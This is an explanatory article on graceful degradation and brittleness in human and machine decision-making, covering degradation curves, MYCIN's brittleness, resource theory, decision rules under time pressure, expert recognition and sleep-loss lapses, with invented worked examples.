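# Graceful degradation and brittleness in human and machine decision-making

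## What it means to degrade gracefully or to be brittle

Graceful degradation is a loss of performance that grows in proportion to the stress on a decision-maker. Stress here means anything that makes a decision harder than normal, such as noise, missing data, overload, unfamiliar cases or damage to the decision-maker. Brittleness is a large or total loss of performance caused by a small change in the input, the conditions or the decision-maker's own parts. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists apply both terms to people and machines. A nurse who decides which patient a doctor should see first can degrade gracefully or be brittle, and so can a trained model (a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to example data) that ranks the same patients.

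The terms matter when deciding how to divide work between people and machines. Engineers have drawn up "Fitts lists" of what each does better, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that graceful degradation appears on such lists as an advantage of people. Whether people really have that advantage is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of stress and on what counts as a graceful loss.

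### Two degradation curves

A degradation curve plots performance against stress. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each of two invented systems gets right at six levels of stress, from none (0) to severe (5).

| Stress level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 50 | 41 |
| System B | 85 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 70 | 66 |

System A is brittle because it loses 42 points between levels 3 and 4, after losing one point at each of the first three steps. System B starts ten points lower but degrades gracefully, losing three or four points at every step. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse once events push a system beyond the boundaries of what it can handle, and A has such a boundary just past level 3. Anyone who tested only as far as level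 3 would find A more accurate and steadier than B, and would see no sign of the collapse.

Which of the two is better? Across levels 0 to 3, A is right 93.5 per cent of the time on average and B 79.75 per cent, a lead for A of 13.75 points. Across levels 4 and 5 the averages are 45.5 and 68, a lead for B of 22.5 points. Let p be the share of cases at levels 4 and 5, and assume that cases spread evenly within each group. Then A makes fewer errors overall as long as

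13.75 × (1 − p) > 22.5 × p,

which holds when p is below about 0.38. So on plain accuracy the brittle system is the better choice unless more than a third of all cases are severe. "Brittle" sounds like a verdict on a system, and by itself it isn't one.

If one case in ten is severe, B becomes preferable to A once an error in a severe case does more than 5.5 times as much harm as an error in an ordinary one. The timing of severe cases also matters. When they are scattered over a year, they do limited harm on any one day. But if a broken data feed pushes every case on one night up to level 4, A gets half of that night's decisions wrong, even though the yearly average barely changes.

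The phrase "in proportion to the stress" in the definition requires a scale of stress, and the choice of scale can make the same decline look sudden or gradual. If level 4 carries ten times the noise of level 3, part of A's collapse is an effect of the spacing. Researchers therefore need to fix the scale independently of performance, which is one of the harder parts of measuring either property.

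### What the stress can be

Each curve describes one kind of stress, and three kinds need separate treatment.

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a misspelt symptom in a triage note or grain in a scan. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on, as when a hospital uses a model trained on adult records in a children's ward. An internal fault is an error inside the decision-maker, such as a corrupted weight in a neural network (one of the stored numbers that determine what the network computes) or a lost feed of laboratory results.

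People face versions of all three. A doctor can misread a colleague's handwriting, move to a country with unfamiliar diseases, or have a stroke. A person or a model may get worse gradually under one of these stresses and fail suddenly under another, so a claim of brittleness is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of stress.

### Accuracy, robustness, resilience and failing safe

People confuse graceful degradation with four related ideas, which the table helps distinguish. Accuracy is the height of the curve at a given point. A is more accurate than B at level 0, but we can't infer from this which is more accurate at level 4.

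Robustness in the strict sense means no loss of performance at all, which would appear as a flat curve. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as sustained performance when the task or the environment changes. The paper treats robustness as relative and a matter of degree, because some changes would make even a theoretically optimal system do worse. The same caution applies to graceful degradation. If someone paints over most of a photograph, for example, every viewer's score will drop. A steep fall is therefore weak evidence of brittleness until one knows how well any system could have done after the change.

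Resilience is recovery after a disruption. A degradation curve cannot show it because the curve has no time axis. The term is used inconsistently, however, and Woods (2015) sorted its technical meanings into four groups: rebound from trauma, robustness, the opposite of brittleness, and adaptability that lasts as conditions keep changing. Woods prefers the opposite of brittleness, and coined "graceful extensibility" for the ability to stretch one's capacity when a surprise arrives. After a bus crash, for example, a hospital extends its capacity if it calls in extra staff, but only degrades gracefully if its existing staff work through the queue a little less accurately. The American standards body NIST combines these ideas in a definition that Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview* reproduces. It counts a system as resilient if it withstands unexpected events, or if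 it maintains its functions and can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

Failing safe means stopping in a harmless state, as a train does when a loss of air pressure applies its brakes. A safe stop looks bad on a degradation curve because useful output drops to zero in a single step. NIST defines "safe" by whether a system endangers life, health, property or the environment, not by its percentage of correct answers.

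### Where the terms come from

David Marr, who built computational theories of vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined graceful degradation early and fairly exactly. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) restated the principle from his 1976 paper that an algorithm for early vision should, wherever possible, deliver "at least some of the answer" from degraded data. He described this as a condition on the continuity between one stage of processing and the next. If a vision system extracts only a rough two-dimensional description from a drawing, the next stage should still be able to compute a rough three-dimensional description of what the drawing represents.

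Systems A and B in the table are either right or wrong, whereas Marr's system gives a less detailed answer. A vague but true answer can be far more useful than a precise but false one, and a simple percentage of right answers doesn't capture this difference. Marr also tentatively suggested that the nervous system tends to use methods that run from coarse to fine and bring in new information at each step. Such methods satisfy the principle almost automatically, because the coarse result already exists when the fine detail is missing.

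Expert systems are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, often as rules, and critics came to call them "brittle". McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word to mean that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of having reached their limits.

His main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician typed short replies to questions about organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. The program matched these replies against rules, each pairing a pattern with an action, and produced a course of antibiotics. Within its intended use, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. Yet if a user reported cholera bacteria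 in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then, because the diarrhoea needs treatment as well. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, so it could not work out that the patient might die before the course ended.

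MYCIN handled Legionnaires' disease differently. Doctors came to understand the bacterium only after the program was finished, and MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when given a new bacterium. This is a crude way to stop, but it is much better than the cholera advice because the physician learns immediately to look elsewhere. The cholera case is an anecdote, not a test, and McCarthy granted that the physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. Still, the two cases show that the same program can stop on one unfamiliar input and give dangerously incomplete advice on another.

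Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's complaint in *CYC*, as they began a planned decade of work on a very large store of everyday knowledge. They attributed brittleness to problems that a program's builders had not foreseen, and explained why people cope better. When specialist knowledge fails to apply, a person falls back on more general knowledge, which is weaker but still useful. After that, the person can turn to analogy. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy force and look for ways to contain it. This would explain a curve like B's, because each step to a weaker method loses only some of the accuracy.

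The evidence for the human half of that account was thin. Lenat and colleagues relied on introspection and historical cases such as Edison's inventions, conceded that it was hard to give an example that didn't look contrived, and left the test of solving problems by analogy to a program they had not yet finished. They wrote about software but did not claim that unforeseen problems defeat only software, and other writers have looked beyond it. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and an energy collapse in Texas as examples of brittle failure, and in both cases human organisations were part of what failed. Woods has written about the brittleness of autonomous systems since 1987, and he complains that people have played it down on the ground that the next technical advance will remove it.

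### The price of peak performance

*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) uses vocabulary from materials science, where glass is brittle because it breaks after absorbing very little energy, and copper is ductile because it deforms a long way before breaking. For a system, stress is the amount by which a parameter exceeds its tolerance, hardness (H) is the level of performance within tolerance, and ductility (D) is the level of performance outside it. A brittle fracture corresponds to a sudden, steep decline in performance, and a ductile fracture to graceful degradation. Reversible strain corresponds to a loss the system can recover from, and plastic strain to one it cannot.

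They then wrote the value of a system as a weighted sum:

Utility = P(within tolerance) × H × U(normal) + P(outside tolerance) × D × U(robust),

where P is a probability and each U is what performance under those conditions is worth to the user. The comparison of A and B above is this equation with tolerance ending at level 3 and both values of U equal. Raising U(robust) does the same work as raising the cost of errors in severe cases.

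Bush and colleagues argued that designers give up ductility to gain peak performance, because more efficient components tend to be more sensitive, much as impurities make a pure metal stronger and more brittle. One of their examples is a communications network that holds some bandwidth in reserve, so it supports fewer users but cuts off fewer calls in progress when conditions worsen. The example is persuasive, but their simulations add less support than they seem to. In the simulated components, a single number for brittleness both raises performance within tolerance and lowers it outside, so the trade-off was built in and was almost certain to appear in the results. Experiments are needed to find out whether real decision-makers must give up accuracy to gain ductility.

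They also proposed a score, hardness divided by ductility. With averages for the two levels, A scores 2.05 and B scores 1.17, which ranks them as one would expect. But if the end of tolerance is moved from level 3 to level 1, A's score falls to 1.37 while B's barely changes. The ratio therefore depends heavily on where the designer sets the end of tolerance. It is also the same for a sudden drop and a gradual decline between the same two averages.

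### The phrase in machine learning

In *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, Dymond (2021) applied the term to trained models, mainly in computer vision. In its older engineering sense, he noted, graceful degradation means that when parts of a system stop working, its performance should fall in the most efficient way possible. For machine learning, he defined it as optimising the drop in performance as a model processes data further and further from its training distribution. This definition changes the source of stress from internal faults to distribution shift, which is one reason engineers and machine-learning researchers can use the same phrase and misunderstand each other.

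Dymond was concerned less about the errors than about how they occur. Models outside their training distribution often give wrong answers with high confidence. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In its only loss to the world champion, its estimated chance of winning was very high until a pivotal move turned the game.

He divided the remedies into passive and active. In a passive approach, the model handles the strange case on its own. It may report low confidence, try to classify a kind of object for which it has a description but no examples, or give a coarser answer. For example, a drone surveying a disaster might report that an area is flooded without naming the type of land underneath, which is another instance of Marr's rough description. In an active approach, the model retrains on new information, such as labels from a human operator.

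Dymond's definition is broad, which makes it useful but also loose. An "optimised" drop could be small, which is robustness, or it could be smooth, or the model could flag it to its operator. Retraining changes the system itself, so it is closer to recovery than to degradation.

### A decline that nobody notices

System B would fully meet the definition of graceful degradation even if it printed its answers in the same form, with the same stated confidence, at every level of stress. A supervisor who checks 20 of its decisions should expect 3 errors at level 0 and between 4 and 5 at level 2. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, so the check is almost useless for detecting the decline. With system A, the supervisor should find 1 error at level 0 and 10 at level 4, a difference that any attentive supervisor would notice.

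Bainbridge raised this objection long before modern machine learning. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than imitate people's gradual decline, which makes failure hard to monitor. She also doubted that a human monitor would catch a slow decline, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. But the hidden failure she described differs slightly from system B's. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and hold the process steady, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. From outside, performance stays flat and then drops suddenly, which is closer to A than to B, so failure can be concealed whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

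Bush and colleagues wanted some failures to come early for the sake of efficiency. If a data packet is going to fail, it should fail near the start of its journey, before the network has done most of the work of carrying it.

The definition still holds, but besides the shape of the curve, a user needs to know whether the decision-maker's output shows where on the curve it is. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, is one way to show this. If B's stated confidence fell from 85 to 66 per cent along with its accuracy, the supervisor could send the doubtful cases elsewhere. A decision-maker can also go further and abstain, declining to decide and passing the case on. If A abstained at levels 4 and 5, and the person who took over were right more than 70 per cent of the time, A and that person together would be more accurate than B at every level in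 the table.

That arrangement needs somebody ready to take over and a process that can wait. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Some processes give an operator several minutes to work out what has happened. Others, such as a pressurised water reactor, can fail within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought, they should not build the plant. An emergency department is more like the aircraft, because patients keep arriving while the triage model is switched off and a nurse still has to prioritise them.

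## How human judgement copes with overload and missing information

A nurse with forty patients waiting can give each of them less attention than a nurse with four, but she rarely stops making decisions. Psychologists first explained this kind of gradual decline by treating attention as a limited supply. That explanation has weaknesses, and there is better evidence that people under pressure switch to simpler ways of deciding. Experience with similar cases also helps people cope, as does a sense of when they might be wrong.

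### Performance and mental resources

Donald Norman, a psychologist, and Daniel Bobrow, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Centre, set out the resource account in *On Data-limited and Resource-limited Processes* (1975). They treated mental activities as programs that compete for processing effort, memory capacity and channels of communication. Their principle of graceful degradation is that performance worsens gradually as these resources run short. This can only happen if a mental process produces usable output before it finishes, much as Marr's vision system could produce a rough description when it couldn't compute a detailed one.

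Norman and Bobrow plotted performance against the resources a person invests in a task and called the curve a performance-resource function. Overload takes resources away, so it moves a person left along the curve. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, goes through their idealised curve point by point. The table below illustrates it with invented numbers for someone writing down words that a colleague dictates over a crackling telephone line, while other jobs compete for attention.

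| Resources invested | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words correct (%) | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 85 | 85 |

With fewer than 10 units of attention the listener makes out no words, because the task needs at least that much to produce any result. At 10 units the listener gets 40 per cent of the words, and the score then climbs steadily to 60 per cent. It levels off between 30 and 40 units because the next useful piece of processing also needs a minimum amount of attention. It then rises again, quickly at first and then more slowly, and stops at 85 per cent because the crackle hides the remaining words.

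Up to 70 units the task is resource-limited, so more effort improves the result. Beyond 70 it is data-limited, so only a clearer line would help. The curve fits the description of a data limit in Navon and Gopher's *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* (1977), where performance can improve only up to a certain level, however many resources a person adds. It doesn't fit Smith's handout, which describes a data limit as more information than a person can cope with.

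The listener in the table can lose 30 of 100 units of attention with no drop in performance. Losing another 30 lowers performance by 25 points. But at the left-hand end of the curve, losing a few units takes performance from 40 per cent to zero. So even the idealised curve behind the principle of graceful degradation includes a sudden collapse, and the principle covers only the part of the curve above the minimum.

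Navon and Gopher compared a person to a farmer who divides land, labour and water between crops. Someone counting the hens and roosters in a barnyard cannot control the light or their own skill at telling the birds apart, but can choose how much attention to give the count. A more accurate count requires more attention, so an overloaded person can cope by accepting a rougher one.

Aiming lower doesn't help when only complete success has value, or when the parts of a task must match. In Navon and Gopher's example of playing the piano, playing better with the right hand can't make up for playing worse with the left, because the performance depends on the two together.

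Their next report, *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in Terms of Resources* (Navon and Gopher, 1978), put the relation into an equation for tasks that allow limited time:

accuracy = time available × processing rate ÷ processing required.

Suppose a person's attention supplies two units of processing a second, and identifying a certain image takes four units. With one second to look, their accuracy is 1 × 2 ÷ 4, or one half. With half a second, it is one quarter. For a more complex image that takes six units, the figures drop to one third and one sixth. A person with unlimited time keeps full accuracy but takes longer to respond. If everything apart from the processing takes one second, they need 1 + 4 ÷ 2 = 3 seconds for the simpler image and 1 + 6 ÷ 2 = 4 seconds for the complex one.

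In this model, accuracy therefore falls in the same way whether the overload comes from less time, more to process, or less attention. The decline is smooth only because Navon and Gopher assumed, for the example, that accuracy rises in a straight line with the amount of processing, so the equation describes graceful degradation but isn't evidence for it.

### Navon's objection

Supporters of the theory disagreed about what it predicted. According to Navon and Gopher, Kantowitz and Knight took it in 1976 to imply that a second task should harm performance on a difficult first task and leave an easy one almost untouched. Navon and Gopher expected roughly the reverse. In their equation, halving the processing rate lowers performance by 25 points on the image that takes four units and by about 17 points on the harder one that takes six. They attribute much of the disagreement to two meanings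 of "difficult", which can refer to the total effort a task takes or to the effort needed for each unit of improvement.

They also allowed that their predicted pattern could vanish or reverse close to a data limit, where extra attention no longer helps. This is reasonable, but it lets an experimenter count the pattern as support when it appears and attribute its absence to a data limit. Almost any result will fit the prediction unless someone establishes the shape of the curve independently.

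Navon later made a much broader objection in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984), arguing that many effects that psychologists attribute to limited resources are equally likely without them. The title refers to a folk tale in which a traveller claims to make soup from a stone while the villagers contribute all the real ingredients, and Navon asked whether "resources" play the same part in psychology as the stone. He also found severe constraints on each of three tests that psychologists considered especially telling, all of which rely on the interaction between difficulty and available resources.

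Navon's deeper complaint was that resource theory is circular. A psychologist sees someone do badly at two tasks at once, infers that resources ran short, and then cites the shortage to explain the poor performance. Navon could tolerate this circularity in a concept that explained and predicted a wide range of observations, but he wrote that resource theory might turn out to be "excess baggage" if it failed to do so. He was still questioning whether the theory was needed in *Is it processing capacity that is being defined?* (Navon, 1998).

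Researchers still disagree about whether mental resources are limited. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) reports that models with unlimited, limited and fixed capacity can all reproduce the effects of load that psychologists commonly take as evidence of a limit. It proposes that attention is a process of choosing information that serves a person's goals. Jameson (1997), however, argued that people who model computer users can take the criticisms into account and still reason about limited mental resources. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens (2008) continued to use a version with several separate pools of resources, which predicts interference between tasks from how demanding they are and how far they draw on the same pools.

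Navon's objection undermines the assumption that naming a shortage of resources explains why performance declines gradually instead of collapsing, but the observations themselves still hold. Navon and Miller point out that people who attempt two tasks at once typically do worse at one or both, or can improve at one only by getting worse at the other. Data limits also still apply, since no amount of attention recovers a word that the telephone line has destroyed.

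In *The Analysis of Resource-limited Vision Systems*, Rensink and Provan (1991) responded to Navon's conclusion by turning to limits that any processor faces, whatever its design, such as limited information, time and space for computation. A system that lacks the time for a complete computation has to replace it with a quicker one, and they described three ways to do this gracefully. It can take in less information, give a coarser output, or compute a less reliable relation between the two. They were writing about early vision and offered these as likely strategies, without testing them on people.

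When people have too little time to make a decision, an obvious option is to take in less information, but it is hard to know what to leave out.

### Three rules for one choice

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied this problem with computer simulations and experiments. They started from rules that a person might use to choose between options that differ in several attributes. Three of these rules matter most here.

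The weighted additive rule multiplies an option's score on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The lexicographic rule picks the option that scores best on the most important attribute, and uses the next attribute only to break a tie. Elimination by aspects also starts with the most important attribute, but it discards every option that falls below a minimum, then does the same with the next attribute until one option is left.

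Suppose an ambulance crew has to choose between three hospitals. The table shows their scores from 0 to 10, with the weights in brackets.

| Hospital | Specialist care (0.5) | Short journey (0.2) | Free beds (0.2) | Access to records (0.1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6.0 |
| East | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 |
| South | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7.3 |

The full rule takes twelve multiplications and picks South. Suppose the crew works through one hospital at a time and has to stop after six multiplications. By then it has a total of 6.0 for North and a partial total of 3.1 for East, and it hasn't looked at South. North is the best option so far, so the ambulance goes to a hospital with poor specialist care.

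The lexicographic rule needs only the three scores for specialist care. South has the highest, so the crew picks South and has time to spare. Elimination by aspects with a minimum of 5 also selects South, because North and East both score below 5 on specialist care.

The example favours the simple rules, because the interrupted full rule would also have picked South if it had been at the top of the list. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* gives a case that favours the full rule, in which two hotels are compared on four attributes with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1. They tie on the most important attribute, Hotel B leads by 2 on the next, and Hotel A leads by 5 on each of the others. The full rule gives Hotel A an advantage of −12 + 15 + 5 = 8. The lexicographic rule stops at the second attribute and picks Hotel B. More time would make no difference, because the rule never uses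 the two attributes on which Hotel A is much better.

Missing information causes a different problem from missing time. If the crew doesn't know South's score for journey time, beds or records, and counts the missing score as zero, South still ranks first. But if the missing score is for specialist care, South's total drops to 2.8 and the crew chooses North under the full rule. They also choose North under the lexicographic rule if they compare only the two hospitals with known scores. Simplifying the rule therefore doesn't help when the most important fact is missing. This is a data limit in Norman and Bobrow's sense, and the crew can overcome it only by finding out about South's specialist care.

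### What happens to each rule when time runs out

Payne, Bettman and Johnson ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), a report that preceded their 1988 journal article. They broke ten decision rules into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted how many each rule used. They simulated time pressure by stopping a rule after 150, 100 or 50 operations. Without a limit, the full weighted sum used 160 operations on average and elimination by aspects used 85, so a limit of 50 was severe for both.

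The researchers tested each rule on 200 randomly generated problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. In some conditions the attributes had similar weights, and in others a few attributes mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also varied whether a problem could include "dominated" options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one.

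A decision rule's result depends partly on how it selects an option when interrupted. The full weighted sum returned the best option it had evaluated so far, while the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects picked at random from the options they had not yet eliminated.

Payne and colleagues measured accuracy by

(value of the option chosen − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best option − value of a random choice),

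where "value" is the full weighted sum. A perfect choice scores 1 and a random choice scores 0 on average. In the ambulance example, the three hospitals have an average value of 6.03, so the interrupted full rule scores (6.0 − 6.03) ÷ (7.3 − 6.03), or about −0.03. The crew would have done slightly better, on average, to pick a hospital blindly.

With unlimited time, some simple rules came surprisingly close to the accuracy of the full rule. The lexicographic rule reached 90 per cent of that accuracy for about 40 per cent of the effort when a few attributes had most of the weight. When the weights were similar and some options were dominated, a rule that ignored the weights and added up the scores reached 89 per cent for about half the effort. No simple rule did well everywhere, though. Some did reasonably well on problems with dominated options but very poorly once the researchers removed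 those options.

Under the most severe limit, the accuracy of the full weighted sum fell from 1.0 to an average of 0.2 on problems with similar weights and no dominated options. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, though the report elsewhere puts its accuracy without a limit at 0.65. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate of the ten rules in three of the four types of problem, and the lexicographic rule also held up well. The comparison is imperfect because 0.2 is for a single type of problem and 0.56 seems to be an average over several, but the weighted sum's accuracy fell much more steeply.

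Payne and colleagues suggest the reason is that, when time is very short, it helps to look at something about every option as early as possible. Rules that go through the options one attribute at a time do this, whereas the full weighted sum may run out of time after the first few options. A hybrid rule that eliminated options until three or fewer remained and then applied the full weighted sum was more accurate than elimination alone under most conditions. With only 50 operations it was less accurate, probably because on small problems it went straight to the full sum.

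The full weighted sum therefore behaves like the brittle system A in the earlier comparison, and elimination by aspects behaves like system B. The steep fall here comes from counting operations, so it is more convincing than the one in Bush and colleagues' simulations, although the full weighted sum starts with a perfect score by definition.

People can switch between decision rules. Someone who uses the full sum when there is plenty of time, and elimination by aspects when there isn't, avoids most of the fall in performance, so the decline can be gradual even though one of the rules is brittle. This switching explains more than a shortage of resources does, because it specifies what a person does differently and predicts which information they will look at.

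The simulation assumes that every operation takes the same time, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. It also assumes that the weights are known and correct. If an ambulance crew were wrong about the importance of specialist care, the full rule would give a poor result, and a rule based only on specialist care would give a worse one.

### What people do against the clock

To test whether people switch in this way, Payne and colleagues gave 16 Duke University undergraduates 40 choices, each between four gambles with the same four possible outcomes. Payoffs ranged from one cent to $9.99. At the end, the researchers picked one problem at random and played the gamble the student had chosen for real money. Half the choices had no time limit, and the other half had a limit of 15 seconds, with a clock on the screen that gradually disappeared.

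Boxes hid the probabilities and payoffs, and each box opened only while the student held the mouse cursor over it. The program recorded which boxes each student opened, in what order and for how long. This improved on most earlier studies, which had inferred people's methods from their final choices and so could not easily distinguish a new method from a hastier version of the old one.

| Average per problem | No limit | 15 seconds |
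|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Total seconds looking | 25.7 | 8.1 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Direction of search (+1 by option, −1 by attribute) | −0.22 | −0.28 |

The clearest effect of time pressure was that students opened about half as many boxes and spent about a quarter less time on each. They averaged 16.7 openings, so a typical student could not have completed a full weighted sum, which requires opening all 20 boxes on the screen. Students also focused slightly more on the most likely outcome, which is the most important attribute in a gamble.

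The evidence that time pressure changed the rule itself is weaker. Students shifted slightly towards comparing gambles one attribute at a time, in line with the simulation, but the change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .059). A measure of how unevenly they divided their time between the attributes rose from 0.31 to 0.38, which was significant. Both changes are in the expected direction, but with 16 students they are weak evidence by themselves.

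Changing the probabilities affected the direction of search far more than the time limit did. When one outcome was much likelier than the others, the measure of direction moved from −0.12 to −0.37. The change in probabilities made no rule harder to use and altered only which rule gave accurate answers, so the students seem to have responded to accuracy as well as to effort. They did so from one problem to the next, since the different types of problem came in random order.

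Switching doesn't fully preserve accuracy. Payne and colleagues cite work by Zakay and Wooler from 1984, in which people under time pressure chose the option with the highest weighted sum less often. They also cite several earlier studies in which people short of time gave more weight to the most important information. So the evidence that people read less and concentrate on what matters doesn't come only from one small group of students.

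People also fail to adapt in some conditions. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which people were penalised for taking longer, as happens when delaying a decision means missing an opportunity. They generally adapted well, but often got the balance wrong when different features of the problem called for opposite adjustments. Under this kind of time pressure, people told to emphasise accuracy earned less on average than people told to emphasise saving effort. Presumably the accuracy group kept deliberating after the extra accuracy had stopped being worth the delay.

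The Duke experiment also made switching rules easier than it is in many real decisions. Students could see the clock and knew from the start how long they had. An ambulance crew that begins the full weighted sum and discovers halfway through that time is up can no longer benefit from a better rule. The students could also see all the attributes of a gamble on a screen, whereas a doctor has to work out which attributes exist and then look for them.

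### Recognising a familiar kind of case

All of these rules involve comparing options, but experienced people often decide without doing so. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders mostly said that they had recognised the type of fire and immediately thought of a suitable action, without weighing it against others.

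Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander notices a few features of the situation and matches them to a familiar type. The type comes with a typical action, expectations about what will happen next, and features to watch. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action in this building. The commander goes ahead if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, and considers another action only if it would fail.

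This process can tolerate missing information because the match doesn't need to be exact. A commander who can't see the back of a building can still recognise most of the pattern and take an action that suits fires of that type. The process can also tolerate time pressure, because the commander has a workable action from the start and uses any extra seconds to improve it. In both respects it resembles Marr's coarse-to-fine methods.

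There is good evidence that experts describe their decisions in this way, but weaker evidence about how well those decisions turn out. Interviews depend on memory, and a person recalling a fire may forget an option they briefly considered. Interviews also do not measure accuracy at several levels of stress, which a degradation curve requires. The best reason to expect accuracy to decline gradually is the mechanism itself.

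How far the finding generalises depends on what people have had a chance to learn. Fire commanders see many fires and usually find out quickly whether an action worked. In a later exchange with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, Klein agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had enough practice with feedback. A doctor who discharges patients and never hears how they fared may feel the same sense of recognition but have much less reason to trust it. A case that looks familiar can also differ in the one feature that matters, and the expert who relies on recognition then chooses the wrong action quickly and confidently.

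### Knowing when to ask, wait or refer

People may notice when their decisions are becoming less reliable and do something about it. In the ambulance example, both rules picked North when South's score for specialist care was missing, and neither answer gave any sign that something was wrong. A crew member can notice the gap and radio South to ask. Such doubt, the human counterpart of calibration and abstention, leads a person to seek the missing fact, wait if waiting is safe, or pass the decision to someone else.

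Psychologists usually study how well people can judge whether they are right by asking them questions about what they see, remember or know, and having them rate their confidence in each answer. On average, people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. When they can skip questions, the answers they give tend to be more accurate. But as questions get harder, confidence usually falls less than accuracy does, so people tend to be overconfident on hard questions, where doubt would be most useful.

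Recognising which cases are doubtful can make a large difference over a series of decisions. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 80 with illnesses familiar to her and 20 with unfamiliar ones. She is right in 90 per cent of the familiar cases and 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions. A specialist would be right in 80 per cent of either group. If she recognises 15 of the unfamiliar cases as doubtful and refers them to the specialist, the total rises to 86. If her doubts are unrelated to her errors and she refers 15 patients at random, about 12 of them will be familiar cases that she would have handled better herself. The loss on those cases cancels the gain on the other three, and the total stays at 80.

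Most of the research behind this account uses short questions with known answers, and many of the participants are students. It shows that people have some ability to judge their own accuracy, but not that a doctor on a busy night will act on that judgement. Noticing doubt takes attention, and an overloaded person has little to spare. Someone who is exhausted may also have a lapse (a brief failure to respond) without being aware of it. Even when a doctor does notice doubt, referring the patient requires someone to refer to. A specialist who can take 15 extra patients on an ordinary day may be unable to take any when a bus crash has filled the department, so knowing one's limits can stop being useful when the most decisions are in doubt.

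## Where human judgement fails abruptly

Most evidence that human performance declines gradually comes from averages over many decisions, which can fall smoothly even when each failure is sudden. Sleep loss is the clearest example. Researchers have also reported abrupt failures in athletes under pressure, in radiologists searching scans, and in people who stick to a mistaken diagnosis.

### Lapses during sleep loss

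Psychologists often measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes a version in which a person watches a screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of one to nine seconds, a counter starts running in milliseconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. The test requires almost no knowledge or reasoning, so a poor score mostly reflects a failure of attention.

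For *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation* (2001), Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges gave the test to 13 people every two hours through 88 hours of sleep deprivation. They built on the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman's observation that people who lose sleep can still perform a task but struggle to do so steadily for more than a few minutes. In their explanation, the mechanisms that start sleep interfere with a person's ability to stay alert. The result is an unstable condition, called state instability, that changes within seconds and is neither fully awake nor asleep.

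An invented example shows what averaging does to such a pattern. Suppose a normal response takes 0.3 seconds and a lapse takes 2 seconds. If q is the share of responses that are lapses, the mean response time is

0.3 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 0.3 + 1.7q.

| Test session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses (%) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Mean response time (seconds) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
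| Median response time (seconds) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each of this person's responses is either as fast as when they were rested or more than six times slower, and none takes 0.47 seconds. The mean response time looks like graceful degradation because it rises by about 0.07 seconds each session.

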